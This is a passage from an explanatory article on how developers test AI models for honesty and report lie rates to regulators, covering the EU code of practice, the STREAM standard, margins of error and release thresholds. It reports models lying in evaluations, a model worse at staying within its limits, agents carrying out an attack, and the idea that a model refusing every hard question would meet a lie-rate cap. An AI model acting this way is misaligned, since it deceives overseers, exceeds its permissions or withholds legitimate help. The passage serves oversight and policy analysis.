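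The investigation also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions and to check whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Those answers would be more useful for deciding whether to release the next model than the motive for one attack.

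### What the reporting rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report with its evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The tests must be good indicators of how the model behaves outside testing, and independent evaluators must normally take part.

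The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these to judge whether the scenarios look realistic, but not to confirm a lie rate. If a model lies in 2% of tests, five random examples have only about a 10% chance of including a lie. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

The code sets no maximum lie rate. Most of the detail in the report goes to officials, as it does under the Act's rules on lie-detection tools used on people, and the public may get only a summary. Developers file the report before putting a model on the market, so a developer that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would not normally have to file one.

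In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a more detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state what score would be worrying, give an example question, identify the version they tested and report the statistical uncertainty. Reports of honesty tests could usefully include the same information. Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4 did not include rates, and the public account of GPT-6.1 Astra has neither a score nor a threshold for concern.

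Miller's paper adds that when a test contains groups of related questions, the developer should treat each group as a cluster when calculating the margin of error, which can make the margin more than three times as wide. STREAM was not designed for tests in which another model decides what counts as a lie, so a standard for honesty tests would also need to cover that judge's two error rates and how they were measured.

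### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

Regulators could require developers to commit in advance to a maximum lie rate for release, but developers have some good reasons to prefer judgement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but worse at staying within its limits. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance. A fixed maximum for one kind of failure could push a developer to make the other kind worse. For instance, a model that refused every difficult question would meet a maximum lie rate.

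A lie rate also counts all lies equally. Under the cost rule, a developer should worry more about one lie that hides a security breach than about a hundred that overpraise a user's poetry. And a threshold cannot account for evidence that nobody expected. Anthropic raised its risk estimate in August 2026 because of incidents that a limit on audit scores would not have covered.

Critics reply that outsiders cannot tell careful judgement from wishful thinking. A developer loses revenue by delaying a model, but much of the harm from releasing a dishonest one falls on other people. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's formal tests no longer reveal much and that the company has come to rely on overall impressions. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI research with its tests, so it relied partly on a survey of its own employees. In *Claude Opus 5*, a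 July 2026 review of that model's card, Mowshowitz still saw no sign of a fix.

Written thresholds do not prevent this if the developer can rewrite them. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic made its threshold for biological and chemical weapons harder to reach and called the change a clarification. He still agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 and thought other companies' systems were worse. His complaints are about dangerous abilities, but honesty is harder to measure, so impressions could easily play an even larger part in decisions about it.

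A developer can set a threshold and still use its judgement. Before testing, it could publish the threshold, the tests and the judge's error rates. If it later decided to release a model that exceeded the threshold, it could explain why in writing, so that readers could see the exception and assess the reasons for it.

The limit should apply to the upper bound of the corrected lie rate, not the best estimate. If a developer tests a model 30 times and detects no lies, the best estimate is zero, which would pass any limit. If the limit on the upper bound were 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent tests with no lies detected, even with a perfect judge, and about 30,000 with a judge that catches a tenth of the lies. This would give developers a reason to run more tests and find a better judge.
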